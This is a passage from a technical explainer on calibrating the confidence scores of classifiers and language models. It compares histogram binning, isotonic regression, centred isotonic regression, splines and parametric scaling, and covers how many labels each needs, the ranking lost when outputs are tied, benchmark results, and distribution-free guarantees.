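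The first rate is the same as the rate for a histogram with the best number of bins. So isotonic regression seems to pool answers about as much as a well-chosen histogram does, without requiring a guess at $L$ or $v$. However, this analysis uses Gaussian noise in place of labels that are 0 or 1.

Rossellini and colleagues proved that, for any data set with $n$ labels of 0 or 1, isotonic regression produces at most about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ blocks. The limit is 20 blocks for 100 labels, 89 for 1,000 and about 410 for 10,000. Every block must have a different average, and small blocks have few possible averages. A block of one label can only average 0 or 1. Blocks of two labels add only 1/2, and blocks of three add 1/3 and 2/3. To make more blocks, isotonic regression has to use larger ones. The five blocks from the twelve answers are the most that any twelve labels can produce.

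Real data usually produce far fewer blocks than this limit because noise merges blocks. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* proves that the expected number of blocks falls as noise rises. In its simulated example with 100 points, making the noise ten times larger reduced the number of blocks from 46 to 13. The outcomes in that example were not limited to 0 and 1, so the binary limit doesn't apply. In a case study of Swedish motorcycle insurance claims, 656 distinct scores gave 23 blocks, an average of about 28 scores per block. The highest block contained only one observation, so the researchers merged it by hand with the one below.

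### The rule of 1,000 labels

The best-known advice on isotonic regression comes from *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005). They trained classifiers on eight two-class problems and calibrated them with Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They used calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 cases, doubling the size at each step, and ran ten trials per problem.

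In the learning curves for all nine types of classifier, Platt scaling had lower squared error than isotonic regression when the calibration set had fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression was always as good or better. scikit-learn's documentation advises against isotonic calibration with far fewer than 1,000 samples.

Two details limit how far the rule applies to language models. First, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana put the classifier's output directly into Platt's formula instead of converting it to log-odds first. This works poorly on overconfident scores, which language models often produce, so Platt scaling on the log-odds might have kept outperforming isotonic regression on larger labelled sets.

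Second, classifiers that were already well calibrated, such as neural networks, gained little from either method at any calibration set size, and small sets made them worse. The noise formula predicts this when $d$ is small.

### Learning curves from a text classifier

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, by Intel researchers Khan and Misri (2026), reports a measurement on Laya, a text encoder with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text and a list of options, such as categories for a support ticket, and gives each option a probability without generating any text.

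The 1,065 test items fell into four groups by type of question and number of options. Khan and Misri fitted a separate map for each group on a limited number of labelled items and measured the ECE on items left out of the fit. The uncorrected ECE averaged 0.143 over the four groups. The table shows how many labelled items per group each method needed to bring that average below 65% of its uncorrected value, or about 0.093.

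| Method | Items per group |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 |
| Platt scaling | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 |

As expected, more flexible methods needed more labels. Temperature scaling levelled off, with its ECE falling only from 0.089 with 10 items per group to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at 40 items per group and had the lowest ECE of the four methods at 320, with 0.046.

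Temperature scaling had an advantage here because it used the probabilities of all the options and the correct option for each question. The other three methods used only the top probability and whether the top option was right. A calibrator for free-form answers usually has only a confidence score and whether the answer was right, so ten labels may not be enough.

The histogram's result depends on choosing a sensible number of bins. The code required about ten items per bin and allowed at most eight bins, so 40 items gave four bins. A fixed default of ten bins would have put four items in each.

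The results for larger numbers of labelled answers are less certain because of the group sizes. The groups held 681, 270, 89 and 25 items, and each fit could use only four fifths of them. The limit of 320 therefore restricted only the largest group, and the smallest never had more than about 20 items to fit, though it still had a quarter of the weight in the average ECE. The results also depended on how the items were divided into folds. With all the available data, isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.108 on one division but averaged 0.074 over ten.

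The data were also artificial. A language model wrote and labelled the items, keeping only those where its two passes agreed. A second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the set. The same generator produced the items on both sides of every split, so real traffic may need more labels.

### Fifty answers to mathematics questions

Ma and colleagues' August 2026 study of mathematics questions is closer to the usual language model setting. The models wrote out their reasoning and a final number, and a script compared the number with the reference answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers scored each answer by the average probability of its final tokens, then fitted calibrators on random samples of different sizes.

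Calibrating with fifty labelled answers substantially reduced ECE on all three datasets, and isotonic regression was often effective at that size. This is compatible with the rule of 1,000, which describes when isotonic regression catches up with Platt scaling, because isotonic regression can start to help before then.

ECE is also easy to reduce here because the raw scores were so far off. On GSMHard, a set of problems with large numbers, Llama was right 35% of the time and its scores had an ECE of 0.62. If someone labelled 50 answers and used the share that were right as the confidence for every answer, that share would have a standard error of 0.07 and the expected ECE would be only about 0.05. The ECE could therefore fall this quickly even if isotonic regression learned only the average accuracy, not how accuracy varies with the score.

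The newer results support the 2005 rule's claim that parametric maps do better with few labels, as the Intel results show. They give less support to its claim that isotonic regression is always at least as good from 1,000 labels upwards. In nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, Berta and colleagues found that smooth maps generally beat binning. Their overall ranking combines calibration sets of different sizes, so it doesn't show how many labels isotonic regression needs to catch up with parametric maps. That number should depend mostly on how badly the shape of the parametric curve fits, and it can be far more than 1,000 when the curve fits well.

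### Why harder questions can need fewer labels

Ma and colleagues found that calibration needed fewer labels on GSMHard than on two easier datasets, GSM8K and SVAMP, where Llama was right about 82% of the time. They explain that a small random sample of easy questions yields mostly confident right answers, which provide little information about how overconfident the model is. Confident errors appear sooner on hard questions. A sample of 50 answers should contain about 32 errors on GSMHard but only 9 on GSM8K.

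The shortage of errors is worse for stronger models. Qwen3-8B-Thinking was right on 95.8% of the GSM8K questions, so 50 answers would contain about two errors on average. There is about a 12% chance that they would contain none, in which case both histogram binning and isotonic regression would give every answer a probability of 1.

The noise formula gives a second way to see this. Treat each dataset as one bin and use its ECE as the gap $d$.

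| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Labels needed to beat the raw scores | Labels for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 1 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 6 | 58 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 23 | 17 |

As questions get harder, the last two columns change in opposite directions. Calibration starts to help with fewer labels, because the scores are further off, but reaching a given precision takes more labels, because labels vary most when accuracy is near one half. The first effect occurs only because these models stay confident when the questions get harder.

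### Making labels go further

Ma and colleagues suggest that calibration sets could include extra wrong answers. This would distort the bin averages unless someone corrects for it. If the scores of right answers have the same distribution in the calibration set and in use, and so do the scores of wrong answers, the correction is simple. Multiply the odds of each output by

$$\frac{\text{overall odds of a right answer in use}}{\text{overall odds of a right answer in the calibration set}}.$$

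For example, suppose half of the calibration answers are right, but 80% are right when the model is in use. The overall odds of a right answer rise from 1 to 4, so an output of 0.5, which has odds of 1, becomes 0.8, which has odds of 4.

The same formula can adapt an old calibrator to a new set of questions. Sun and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 labels from an old source, where 50% of the labels were 1, and 100 labels from a new source, where 10% were 1. On the new source, the old calibrator had an average squared error of 0.019, and a histogram fitted only to the 100 new labels had an error of 0.051. Adjusting the old calibrator with the new base rate reduced its error to 0.0034, because 100 labels are enough to estimate a single base rate.

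The simulation satisfied the assumption about the scores exactly, but real datasets may not. Old labels can make calibration worse if they are used without any adjustment. When Ma and colleagues took the isotonic map fitted for Llama on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, the ECE rose by 0.189. Llama got most of the GSMHard questions wrong and most of the GSM8K questions right, so the map probably gave probabilities that were too low on GSM8K.

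### Labels for testing the calibrator

Testing a calibrator takes labels too, and with few of them, noise raises the measured ECE. With 500 test answers in ten equal-mass bins and an accuracy of about 0.8 in each, even perfectly calibrated scores would have a measured ECE of about 0.045. Khan and Misri simulated the ECE that the uncorrected Laya scores would have by chance if those scores were perfectly calibrated. In 95% of simulations, it stayed below 0.05 for the group of 681 items and below 0.20 for the group of 25.

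Cross-fitting uses the same labels for both fitting and testing. It splits the labelled answers into five parts, fits the calibrator on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Each test therefore uses only answers that the calibrator was not fitted on, and the final calibrator can still use every label.

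## Why do the outputs collapse into few values, and what is lost?

Histogram binning and isotonic regression give groups of answers the same corrected probability, so hundreds of different scores may be reduced to ten or twenty values. Within a group, the corrected probability no longer shows which answers had higher scores. The outputs may be well calibrated but still separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the raw scores did, which is an increase in refinement loss.

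### Where the ties come from

Histogram binning gives at most one distinct output per bin. It often gives fewer, because a bin with few labels has few possible averages, so two bins may have the same average. On the twelve answers, one bin gives one distinct output, two or three bins give two, and four or six bins give three. Twelve bins give only two, because each bin holds a single label and its output is therefore 0 or 1.

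Rossellini and colleagues point out that their limit of about $0.88\,n^{2/3}$ blocks for isotonic regression also holds for histogram binning and any other method that gives each group its average label. Their simulations suggest that on ordinary data with 0-or-1 labels, the number of blocks grows only like $n^{1/3}$, the rate already known for Gaussian noise.

Isotonic regression pools neighbours whose labels are out of order, which often happens by chance alone. If two neighbouring groups of 100 answers have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.82, the group with the lower true accuracy will have the higher share of right answers about 36% of the time. Isotonic regression will then give some answers from both groups the same output. With 1,000 answers in each group, this still happens about 13% of the time.

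The weaker the relation between score and accuracy, the more often this happens. The proof in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* that noise reduces the expected number of blocks covers outcomes of the form

$$Y_i=\mu_i+\sigma\epsilon_i,\qquad \mu_1<\mu_2<\dots<\mu_n,$$

where the $\mu_i$ are the true averages, $\epsilon_i$ is noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. Dividing every outcome by $\sigma$ doesn't change the blocks, so more noise has the same effect as a flatter trend, and a flatter trend leaves smaller gaps to keep neighbours apart. Correctness labels don't fit this model exactly, because the true accuracy already fixes how much a 0-or-1 label varies. But the flat-trend version carries over. If a model's scores say little about whether its answers are right, isotonic regression will return few values however many different scores go in.

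Predictions are sometimes tied before calibration starts, as often happens with verbalized confidence and agreement among samples. Rounding can also create ties. In single precision, which stores about seven digits, log-odds of 18 and 25 both become a probability of exactly 1. To test whether this rounding matters for image classifiers, Berta and colleagues fitted temperature scaling in *CalArena* to both the stored probabilities and the unrounded values behind them. The Brier scores agreed to the fifth decimal place.

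Scores crowded near 1 also cause trouble for parametric maps. Khan and Misri found that when nearly all the scores in a group are close to 1, the usual fitting procedure for Platt scaling produces a huge slope unless the code limits the size of each step.

### What a gate loses on the twelve answers

Suppose a gate shows an answer to the user if the answer's confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person. The table shows how many of the twelve answers the gate can show with each set of scores. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, the measure of ranking introduced with isotonic regression.

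| Scores | Different values | Questions the gate can answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 12 | any number from 0 to 12 | 0.77 |
| Three-bin histogram | 2 | 0, 8 or 12 | 0.73 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 0, 3, 6, 8, 11 or 12 | 0.84 |

The histogram outputs only 0.25 and 0.75, so a threshold of 0.8 blocks every answer. Yet five of the six answers with the highest raw scores are right, an accuracy of 83%. A gate that ranked answers by raw score could have shown those six.

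The AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the five wrong ones, which makes 35 pairs. The raw scores put 27 pairs in the correct order and 8 in the wrong one. Histogram binning ties nine of the correctly ordered pairs and six of the wrongly ordered ones. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so these ties lower the AUROC.

Isotonic regression ties five pairs, all of which the raw scores had in the wrong order. This happens because the method uses the labels to merge answers where a right one scores below a wrong one.

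### Why the higher AUROC may not last

On new answers, those labels no longer help, and if accuracy really rises with the score, each merge throws away some correct orderings. Take two scores with true accuracies $p<q$, and draw one answer at each. The chance that only the higher-scoring answer is right exceeds the chance that only the lower-scoring one is right by

$$q(1-p)-p(1-q)=q-p.$$

A tie gives up half of that advantage. The loss is small for neighbours with nearly equal accuracy and large for a wide bin.

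As a numerical example, suppose the true accuracies at the twelve scores lie on the Platt curve fitted earlier, which rises from 0.24 to 0.97, and that each score is equally common among new answers. Suppose also that each group's output equals its true average accuracy, so that only the ties matter.

| Scores | AUROC on new answers | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.78 | 0.187 |
| Five groups from isotonic regression | 0.77 | 0.189 |
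| Two groups from the histogram | 0.68 | 0.208 |

The isotonic groups now rank slightly worse than the raw scores, although they looked much better on the data used to fit them. Histogram binning worsens the ranking far more because its upper group covers accuracies from 0.46 to 0.97.

The rise in refinement loss has a simple formula. If $C$ is the true accuracy at an answer's score, grouping adds

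$$E\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid\text{group})\bigr],$$

the average variance of the true accuracy inside the groups. Merging scores that have the same accuracy costs nothing. This is also the term $L^2/(12B^2)$ in the earlier calculation of the best number of bins.

### Why ECE misses the loss

ECE ignores how different the groups are from each other, which is why giving every answer the base rate can earn a perfect 0.

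The usual binned estimate goes further and can favour the coarser map. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right. Map A gives every answer 0.8. Map B spreads its outputs evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, and both are perfectly calibrated. With 500 test answers in $k$ equally filled bins, chance differences between confidence and accuracy produce a measured ECE of about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,k}{500}},$$

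where $p$ is the accuracy, and 0.8 is the average size of a standard normal error (its match with the accuracy here is a coincidence). Map A fills a single bin, since all its outputs are equal, and gets an ECE of about 0.014. Map B fills all of the 15 bins that a typical test uses and gets about 0.054. The more informative map appears to be almost four times worse calibrated. Its expected Brier score is the better of the two, at 0.157 against 0.160.

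A second bias works in the other direction. If a smooth map is too high for some answers in a test bin and too low for others, the errors cancel and the estimated calibration error is too low. Which bias is larger depends on the size of the test set and the shape of the errors. Berta and colleagues conclude that binned ECE favours binned calibrators, and they report it only as a diagnostic in their benchmark.

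### The CalArena benchmark

*CalArena*, which Berta and colleagues published in May 2026, is the largest comparison of these methods so far. It contains nearly 2,000 experiments, each a pair of a trained model and a data set. The 1,159 two-class experiments come from three sources:

- 832 pair eight classical models, such as random forests and boosted trees, with 104 tabular data sets.
- 314 pair 11 newer models with 30 tabular data sets.
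- 13 use image classifiers, on medical scans and on photographs sorted into animals and machines.

The rest have more than two classes. In every experiment, Berta and colleagues fitted the calibrators on a model's validation predictions and judged them on its test predictions.

Their main measure is post-hoc improvement, the fall in the Brier score:

$$\Phi(g)=\text{BS}_{\text{before}}-\text{BS}_{\text{after}}.$$

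A calibrator can't reduce refinement loss, so any improvement must come from better calibration. If the calibrator also increases refinement loss, $\Phi$ shrinks or turns negative. In the leave-one-out test on the twelve answers, $\Phi$ would be −0.020 for two bins, −0.093 for three and −0.115 for isotonic regression.

The table gives the average improvement multiplied by 100, then each method's rank on ECE among 20 entries, including the uncorrected model. Quadratic scaling is Platt scaling with an extra term for the square of the log-odds.

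| Method | Classical tabular | Newer tabular | Images | ECE ranks, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 13, 7, 12 |
| Platt scaling on the log-odds | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 17, 11, 13 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.35 | 0.22 | 2.85 | 11, 13, 14 |
| Centred isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 | 10, 10, 18 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | 5, 5, 11 |
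| Equal-width histogram | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Equal-mass histogram | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | 1, 3, 15 |

On the tabular data, equal-mass histogram binning ranks first and third on ECE but last both times on the Brier score. Someone who chose a calibrator by ECE there would have picked one of the few methods that made the predictions worse. BBQ and scaling-binning show the same pattern.

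On the image classifiers, equal-mass binning improved the Brier score by 0.026. The classifiers' raw scores were much further off, so even a coarse correction reduced calibration loss by more than it increased refinement loss.

Data sets differ so much that every method's 95% interval for the tabular averages includes zero. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by win rate, the share of the other entries that a method beats in an experiment. On the classical tabular models, the best win rate is only about 0.6 and the uncorrected model gets about 0.5, so the choice of calibrator hardly matters. On the newer tabular models, the best three methods exceed 0.7 while the uncorrected model stays below 0.5. On images, the best method exceeds 0.8 and the uncorrected model falls below 0.2. Quadratic, Platt and beta scaling rank highest on average across the three groups, followed by spline calibration.

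The most extreme collapse comes from ImageNet, where a classifier chooses among 1,000 classes. When Berta and colleagues calibrated each class's probability separately with equal-mass histogram binning, accuracy fell by 74 percentage points even though the ECE improved. This can happen because, with ten bins, the top bin for "goldfish" holds a tenth of all images, but only about one image in a thousand shows a goldfish, so the bin's output can't be much above 0.01. The average image lands in the top bin of 100 different classes, all with tiny and often identical outputs, so the correct class no longer stands out. Calibrating a single confidence score for an answer already chosen avoids this failure, because it can't change the answer.

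*CalArena* includes no language models, so it is unclear how far its results apply to them. Berta and colleagues leave them for future work and note that next-token prediction has too many classes for most of the methods. Deciding whether a finished answer is right involves only two classes, so every two-class method in the benchmark would work there. But a language model's scores may have more ties than those of a tabular model. The benchmark also used fixed settings, including ten bins for both histogram methods whatever the size of the calibration set, so a well-chosen number of bins might do better.

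### Centred isotonic regression

Centred isotonic regression keeps the blocks of isotonic regression but removes most of the flat stretches. It places each block's value at the block's average score and connects these points with straight lines. Oron and Flournoy (2017) designed the method, described in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, for studies that estimate how the chance of a response rises with drug dose.

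On the twelve answers, the block from 0.74 to 0.78 has a value of 1/2 and an average score of 0.76. The next block runs from 0.83 to 0.91, with a value of 2/3 and an average score of 0.87. A score of 0.85 therefore gets

$$\frac12+\frac{0.85-0.76}{0.87-0.76}\left(\frac23-\frac12\right)\approx0.64,$$

where isotonic regression gives 0.67. The twelve answers now have ten different outputs instead of five. Only the top three still share a value, because the method leaves runs of 0s and 1s at the ends flat.

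The pooled accuracy is assigned to the middle of the block because it is a good estimate there, but too high at the bottom of the block and too low at the top. When a lower score shows a higher accuracy than its neighbour, chance has probably pushed the lower score's accuracy up or the higher score's accuracy down. Averaging the two largely cancels these errors. Oron and Flournoy show that the errors cancel properly when accuracy changes slowly within the block or is close to one half. Otherwise, the curve runs slightly low near 0 and slightly high near 1, where most language model scores lie.

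In simulations, the method had substantially smaller errors than isotonic regression at the sample sizes common in dose studies. It also did better in the leave-one-out test on the twelve answers, with a Brier score of 0.296 compared with 0.355 for isotonic regression, but the raw scores did better than both, at 0.240.

*CalArena* also found that the centred version did better on tabular data. Plain isotonic regression did better on the 13 image experiments, so smoothing doesn't always help. Neither version fixes the outputs of exactly 0 and 1. On the classical tabular models, both raised the average log loss by 0.16.

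### Splines and other ways to keep more values

A smoothing spline is a flexible curve with a penalty on bending. The version in *CalArena* chooses the curve $S$ that minimises the prediction loss plus

$$\lambda\int S''(x)^2\,dx.$$

A large $\lambda$ forces the curve towards a straight line, while a small one lets it follow individual labels. Like isotonic regression, the method assumes no particular formula, but it gives nearby scores nearby outputs instead of identical ones. Its fourth place suggests that flexibility was not what limited the histograms' performance.

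Another version fits a spline to the running count of right answers and uses the slope of that smooth curve as its output. Isotonic regression starts from the same graph but uses the slopes of a string pulled tight beneath it. The running count is much less noisy than the individual labels, so the spline needs no separate bending penalty. The method did well on the tabular data and ranked 15th on the images.

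The simplest fix is to keep the raw score next to the corrected probability and use it to break ties. Since the three-bin map never decreases on the twelve answers, this restores the raw order and the AUROC of 0.77, and the gate can again be set to let through any number of answers. This suits a team that can check 50 answers a day and wants the 50 least certain. But the probabilities are as coarse as before, so a threshold of 0.8 still blocks every answer.

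Adding a tiny multiple of the raw score to each output, say 0.000001 times the score, makes every output different and so restores the ranking lost to ties. In the example with known accuracies, the histogram's refinement loss would then drop from 0.208 back to 0.187. Calibration loss would rise by the same 0.021, so the Brier score would barely change and the probabilities would be no more accurate.

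None of these methods can separate answers whose raw scores are equal, because that takes more information than the score. Khan and Misri note that, on multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling uses the probabilities of all the options. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.6. The first question has one other option, with probability 0.4, and the second has three other options that share the 0.4 equally. A temperature of 2 turns the first 0.6 into 0.55 and the second into 0.41.

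### When a few values are enough

A calibrated forecast is of little use for decisions if it carries little information. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares two rain forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first always predicts 50% and is perfectly calibrated. The second correctly predicts 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the remaining days it predicts 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but for any decision, following it gives an average outcome at least as good as following the first.

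Collapsing calibrated scores into groups can never improve a decision either, but it may not make one worse. For the twelve scores with known accuracies, we can assign a payoff of $1-t$ to showing a right answer, $-t$ to showing a wrong one, and 0 to declining. An answer is then worth showing if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The table compares a gate that uses all twelve accuracies with one that uses only the two group averages, 0.32 and 0.72.

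| Threshold $t$ | Average payoff, twelve values | Average payoff, two values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| 0.50 | 0.147 | 0.144 |
| 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| 0.80 | 0.026 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.43, the two values give the same payoff as twelve because the boundary between the groups lies where the decision changes. At 0.80, the coarse gate shows no answers, so its payoff is zero. The largest loss over all thresholds is 0.051, at about 0.72. Feng and colleagues generalize this number to the informativeness gap, the largest difference in payoff over all decisions with limited stakes. For these two sets of outputs, the gap is 0.10, about twice as large, because it also covers decisions in which declining to show an answer amounts to betting against it.

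A few output values are enough when the application has one fixed threshold and a bin edge lies close to it. A developer who knows the threshold can put an edge there. If many users will set their own thresholds, or if the threshold may change later, a map with more output values is safer.

Collapsing the outputs also loses little when accuracy barely varies with the score. If accuracy rises steadily from 0.60 to 0.95, giving all scores in each of five equal-mass bins the same value adds only about 0.0004 to the Brier score. With 1,000 labels, noise in the bin averages adds about twice as much.

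Having few values also makes it practical for people to inspect each group. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* applies isotonic regression to a neural network that predicts the cost of a claim in the Swedish motorcycle data from the motorcycle's age and risk class. This reduces the network's 126 different predictions to 18. Plotting the 18 groups showed that the two features interact, a pattern that a simple decision tree missed. Similarly, a reviewer could read a sample of a language model's answers at each confidence level and look for a common type of mistake.

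Having few values also makes it easy to check whether each one matches the accuracy of the answers that receive it. If 1,000 test answers are spread evenly over five values, each value has about 200 labels, and the standard error of its measured accuracy is at most about 0.035. A map that gives every answer a different output can't be checked this directly, because each output has only one label. Proofs of calibration that hold for every data distribution also depend on values repeating.

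## What can be guaranteed, and what can a parametric map guarantee?

With enough labelled answers, histogram binning can guarantee, with a chosen probability, that all its outputs are within a chosen margin of the true accuracy, whatever the distribution of scores and labels. With ten bins, guaranteeing a margin of 0.10 with 90% probability requires about 2,660 labels. Temperature, Platt and beta scaling can't provide such a guarantee for continuous scores, however many labels they use. They may still be better calibrated than histogram binning on real data, but showing that requires an assumption about how accuracy changes with the score.

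### Marginal and conditional guarantees

A guarantee has a margin $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\alpha$. Let $A(r)$ be the true accuracy of all the answers to which the fitted calibrator $g$ gives the output $r$. Gupta and Ramdas define two guarantees, both of which must hold for every data distribution:

$$\text{Marginal: }\ P\bigl(|A(g(S))-g(S)|\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge1-\alpha$$

$$\text{Conditional: }\ P\bigl(|A(r)-r|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every output } r\bigr)\ge1-\alpha$$

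In the marginal version, both the calibration set and the new answer are random. With $\alpha=0.1$, a new answer has at least a 90% chance of getting an output within the margin. In the conditional version, only the calibration set is random, and all the outputs must be within the margin at once.

Suppose a map outputs 0.2 for 90% of answers and 0.8 for the rest, and the true accuracies are 0.3 and 0.6. With a margin of 0.1, the map is within the margin for 90% of answers, but it doesn't meet the conditional guarantee because the output of 0.8 is off by 0.2. Its ECE is 0.11. The conditional guarantee is the useful one for someone who acts on rare outputs, for example by sending the few low-confidence answers to a human.

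Neither guarantee concerns refinement. A single bin for all answers needs only 150 labels for a margin of 0.10 at $\alpha=0.1$.

### Why outputs have to repeat

Temperature, Platt and beta scaling are one-to-one (injective), meaning they never give two different scores the same output. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that no one-to-one calibrator can have a distribution-free guarantee whose margin shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows.

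Calibration is hard to guarantee for continuous scores because they hardly ever repeat, so the calibration set has only one label for each score. For example, two models might each be right half the time. The first has an even chance of being right at every score. The second is always right at some scores and always wrong at others, with the two kinds of score finely mixed and no score seen twice. Their calibration sets look alike, even though an output of 0.5 is perfect for the first model and off by 0.5 on every answer of the second.

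The proof turns this into four steps:

1. If $g(s)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the accuracy, then the interval from $g(s)-\varepsilon$ to $g(s)+\varepsilon$ contains the accuracy. Because $g$ is one-to-one, the accuracy at an output is the same as the accuracy at the raw score behind it.
2. Draw a very long list of answers from the real distribution, and treat random picks from this list as a distribution of their own. No two answers on the list share a score, so the accuracy at each score is simply that answer's label, 0 or 1. The guarantee covers this distribution too, so the interval must contain the label with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
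3. If the list is long enough, a calibration set and a new answer picked from it will almost never include the same answer twice. They then look exactly like draws from the real distribution, so the interval must contain the label there as well.
4. Let the real labels be fair coin flips. An interval that contains only one of 0 and 1 catches the label half the time. To do better it must sometimes contain both, which requires $\varepsilon\ge0.5$.

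A map that always outputs 0.5 achieves a margin of 0.5 without any labels. Gupta and colleagues state a weaker bound, $2\varepsilon\ge0.5-\alpha$, which is enough to keep the margin from shrinking to zero. They prove the result only for one-to-one maps but conjecture that it extends to every parametric map with continuous output.

Binning escapes because many answers share each output, so the calibration set has many labels for each output.

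If a model verbalizes its confidence using only twenty different numbers, the scores repeat and the proof doesn't apply. Temperature scaling still has no guarantee there, because one fitted parameter can't match twenty arbitrary accuracies. But anyone with enough labels can measure the method's error at each stated number.

### The number of labels for histogram binning

Take a bin with edges chosen in advance, $m$ labels and a true accuracy of $\pi$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, gives

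$$P\bigl(|\text{average label}-\pi|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

If each of the $B$ bins may fail with probability $\alpha/B$, the chance that any of them fails is at most $\alpha$. Setting the right-hand side to $\alpha/B$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin. Gupta and Ramdas proved that almost the same formula holds for equal-mass bins when the same answers determine both the edges and the averages. With $b$ labels per bin, the conditional guarantee has the margin

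$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2(b-1)}},$$

where the logarithm is natural. For ten bins and $\alpha=0.1$, $\log 200\approx5.30$, so a margin of 0.10 needs $b-1=5.30/0.02\approx265$, or 266 labels per bin. The table gives the requirements for other choices at the same $\alpha$.

| Bins | Labels per bin for ±0.10 | Total | Labels per bin for ±0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 186 | 372 | 739 | 1,478 |
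| 5 | 232 | 1,160 | 923 | 4,615 |
| 10 | 266 | 2,660 | 1,061 | 10,610 |
| 20 | 301 | 6,020 | 1,200 | 24,000 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many labels. On the twelve answers, three bins have a margin of 0.83, which is almost no guarantee.

Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 labels, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. The earlier formula for minimising squared error gives about 9, 16 and 26 bins for the same numbers of labels. A conditional guarantee works better with fewer bins because it fails if even one bin is inaccurate.

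The bound is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even when accuracy is near 0.5, where labels vary most. For a margin of 0.10 with ten bins, the usual normal approximation would require 166 labels per bin at an accuracy of 0.5 and only 60 at 0.9. For bins fixed in advance, Gupta and colleagues give another bound that uses the observed variance of the labels. At an accuracy of 0.95 and 1,060 labels per bin, its margin is 0.039, compared with 0.05 for Hoeffding's. With 266 labels per bin, its margin is slightly wider than Hoeffding's.

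The marginal guarantee needs fewer labels because it doesn't require all the bins to be within the margin at once, so $\log(2/\alpha)$ replaces $\log(2B/\alpha)$. With ten bins, a margin of 0.10 then requires about 1,500 labels. This version adds a tiny random number to each bin's output so that no two bins share a value.

For verbalized confidence, a table with one row per stated number fits the theory well, because the rows don't depend on the labels and there are no ties to break at random. Suppose the table has 20 rows and $\alpha=0.1$. A row with 684 labels, which is how many times Gemini replied "100" in a calibration set of 1,000, has a margin of 0.07, while a row with eight labels has a margin of 0.61.

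### Using the same answers for edges and averages

Equal-mass binning sets the bin edges from the scores of the same answers whose labels it averages. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent labels, and it isn't obvious that they remain independent once the edges depend on these answers.

Gupta and Ramdas solve this with a property of sorted samples, or order statistics. Suppose there are two bins, with the edge at the median score of 0.81. From the edge, we know only that half of the other answers scored below 0.81. Those answers are independent draws from all the answers the model would score below 0.81, as is any new answer in the lower bin. The answer at the edge is an exception because its score is exactly 0.81. Leaving it out makes the remaining labels in each bin independent, and the same argument works for any number of edges.

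Zadrozny and Elkan's original method keeps the edge answers in the bin averages. One extra label moves a bin's average by at most $1/b$, so the margin grows by that amount. About 2,900 labels, instead of 2,660, are then enough for a margin of ±0.10 with ten bins.

Earlier proofs avoided the problem by splitting the calibration set, using one part for the edges and the other for the averages. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that for ten bins, a margin of 0.10 and $\alpha=0.1$, the split-sample theorem from 2020 requires about 17,500 labels, with 8,000 for the edges and 9,500 for the averages. This gives only the marginal guarantee. Even that total assumes that a constant in the proof could be reduced from at least 2,000 to 100. At 2,000, the edges alone would require about 166,000 labels.

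Results are much better on real data. On the credit card data, the split method reached the same marginal target with 1,000 labels, and the unsplit method reached it with 500. With 1,000 labels each, the unsplit method's predictions were within 0.05 of the true rate for 79% of customers, compared with 63% for the split method.

All these formulas assume that the number of labels doesn't depend on the labels' values. A team that marks answers in batches and stops when the result looks good breaks this assumption. Gupta and colleagues give a bound for bins fixed in advance that holds at every sample size at once, so the team can stop at any point. However, the margin is wider. With ten bins, 1,060 labels in each and an accuracy of 0.8, it is about 0.15 instead of 0.05.

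### What holds for isotonic regression

Like any form of binning, isotonic regression is exactly calibrated on its own calibration set, but this is no evidence that it works on new answers. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) prove in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* that the only methods that are exactly calibrated on their own calibration set are those that sort answers into groups and give each group its average label, as decision trees also do.

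The order-statistics argument doesn't apply to isotonic regression, because the edges of its blocks depend on the labels. For example, the top block usually begins just above the wrong answer with the highest confidence, so it isn't a fair sample.

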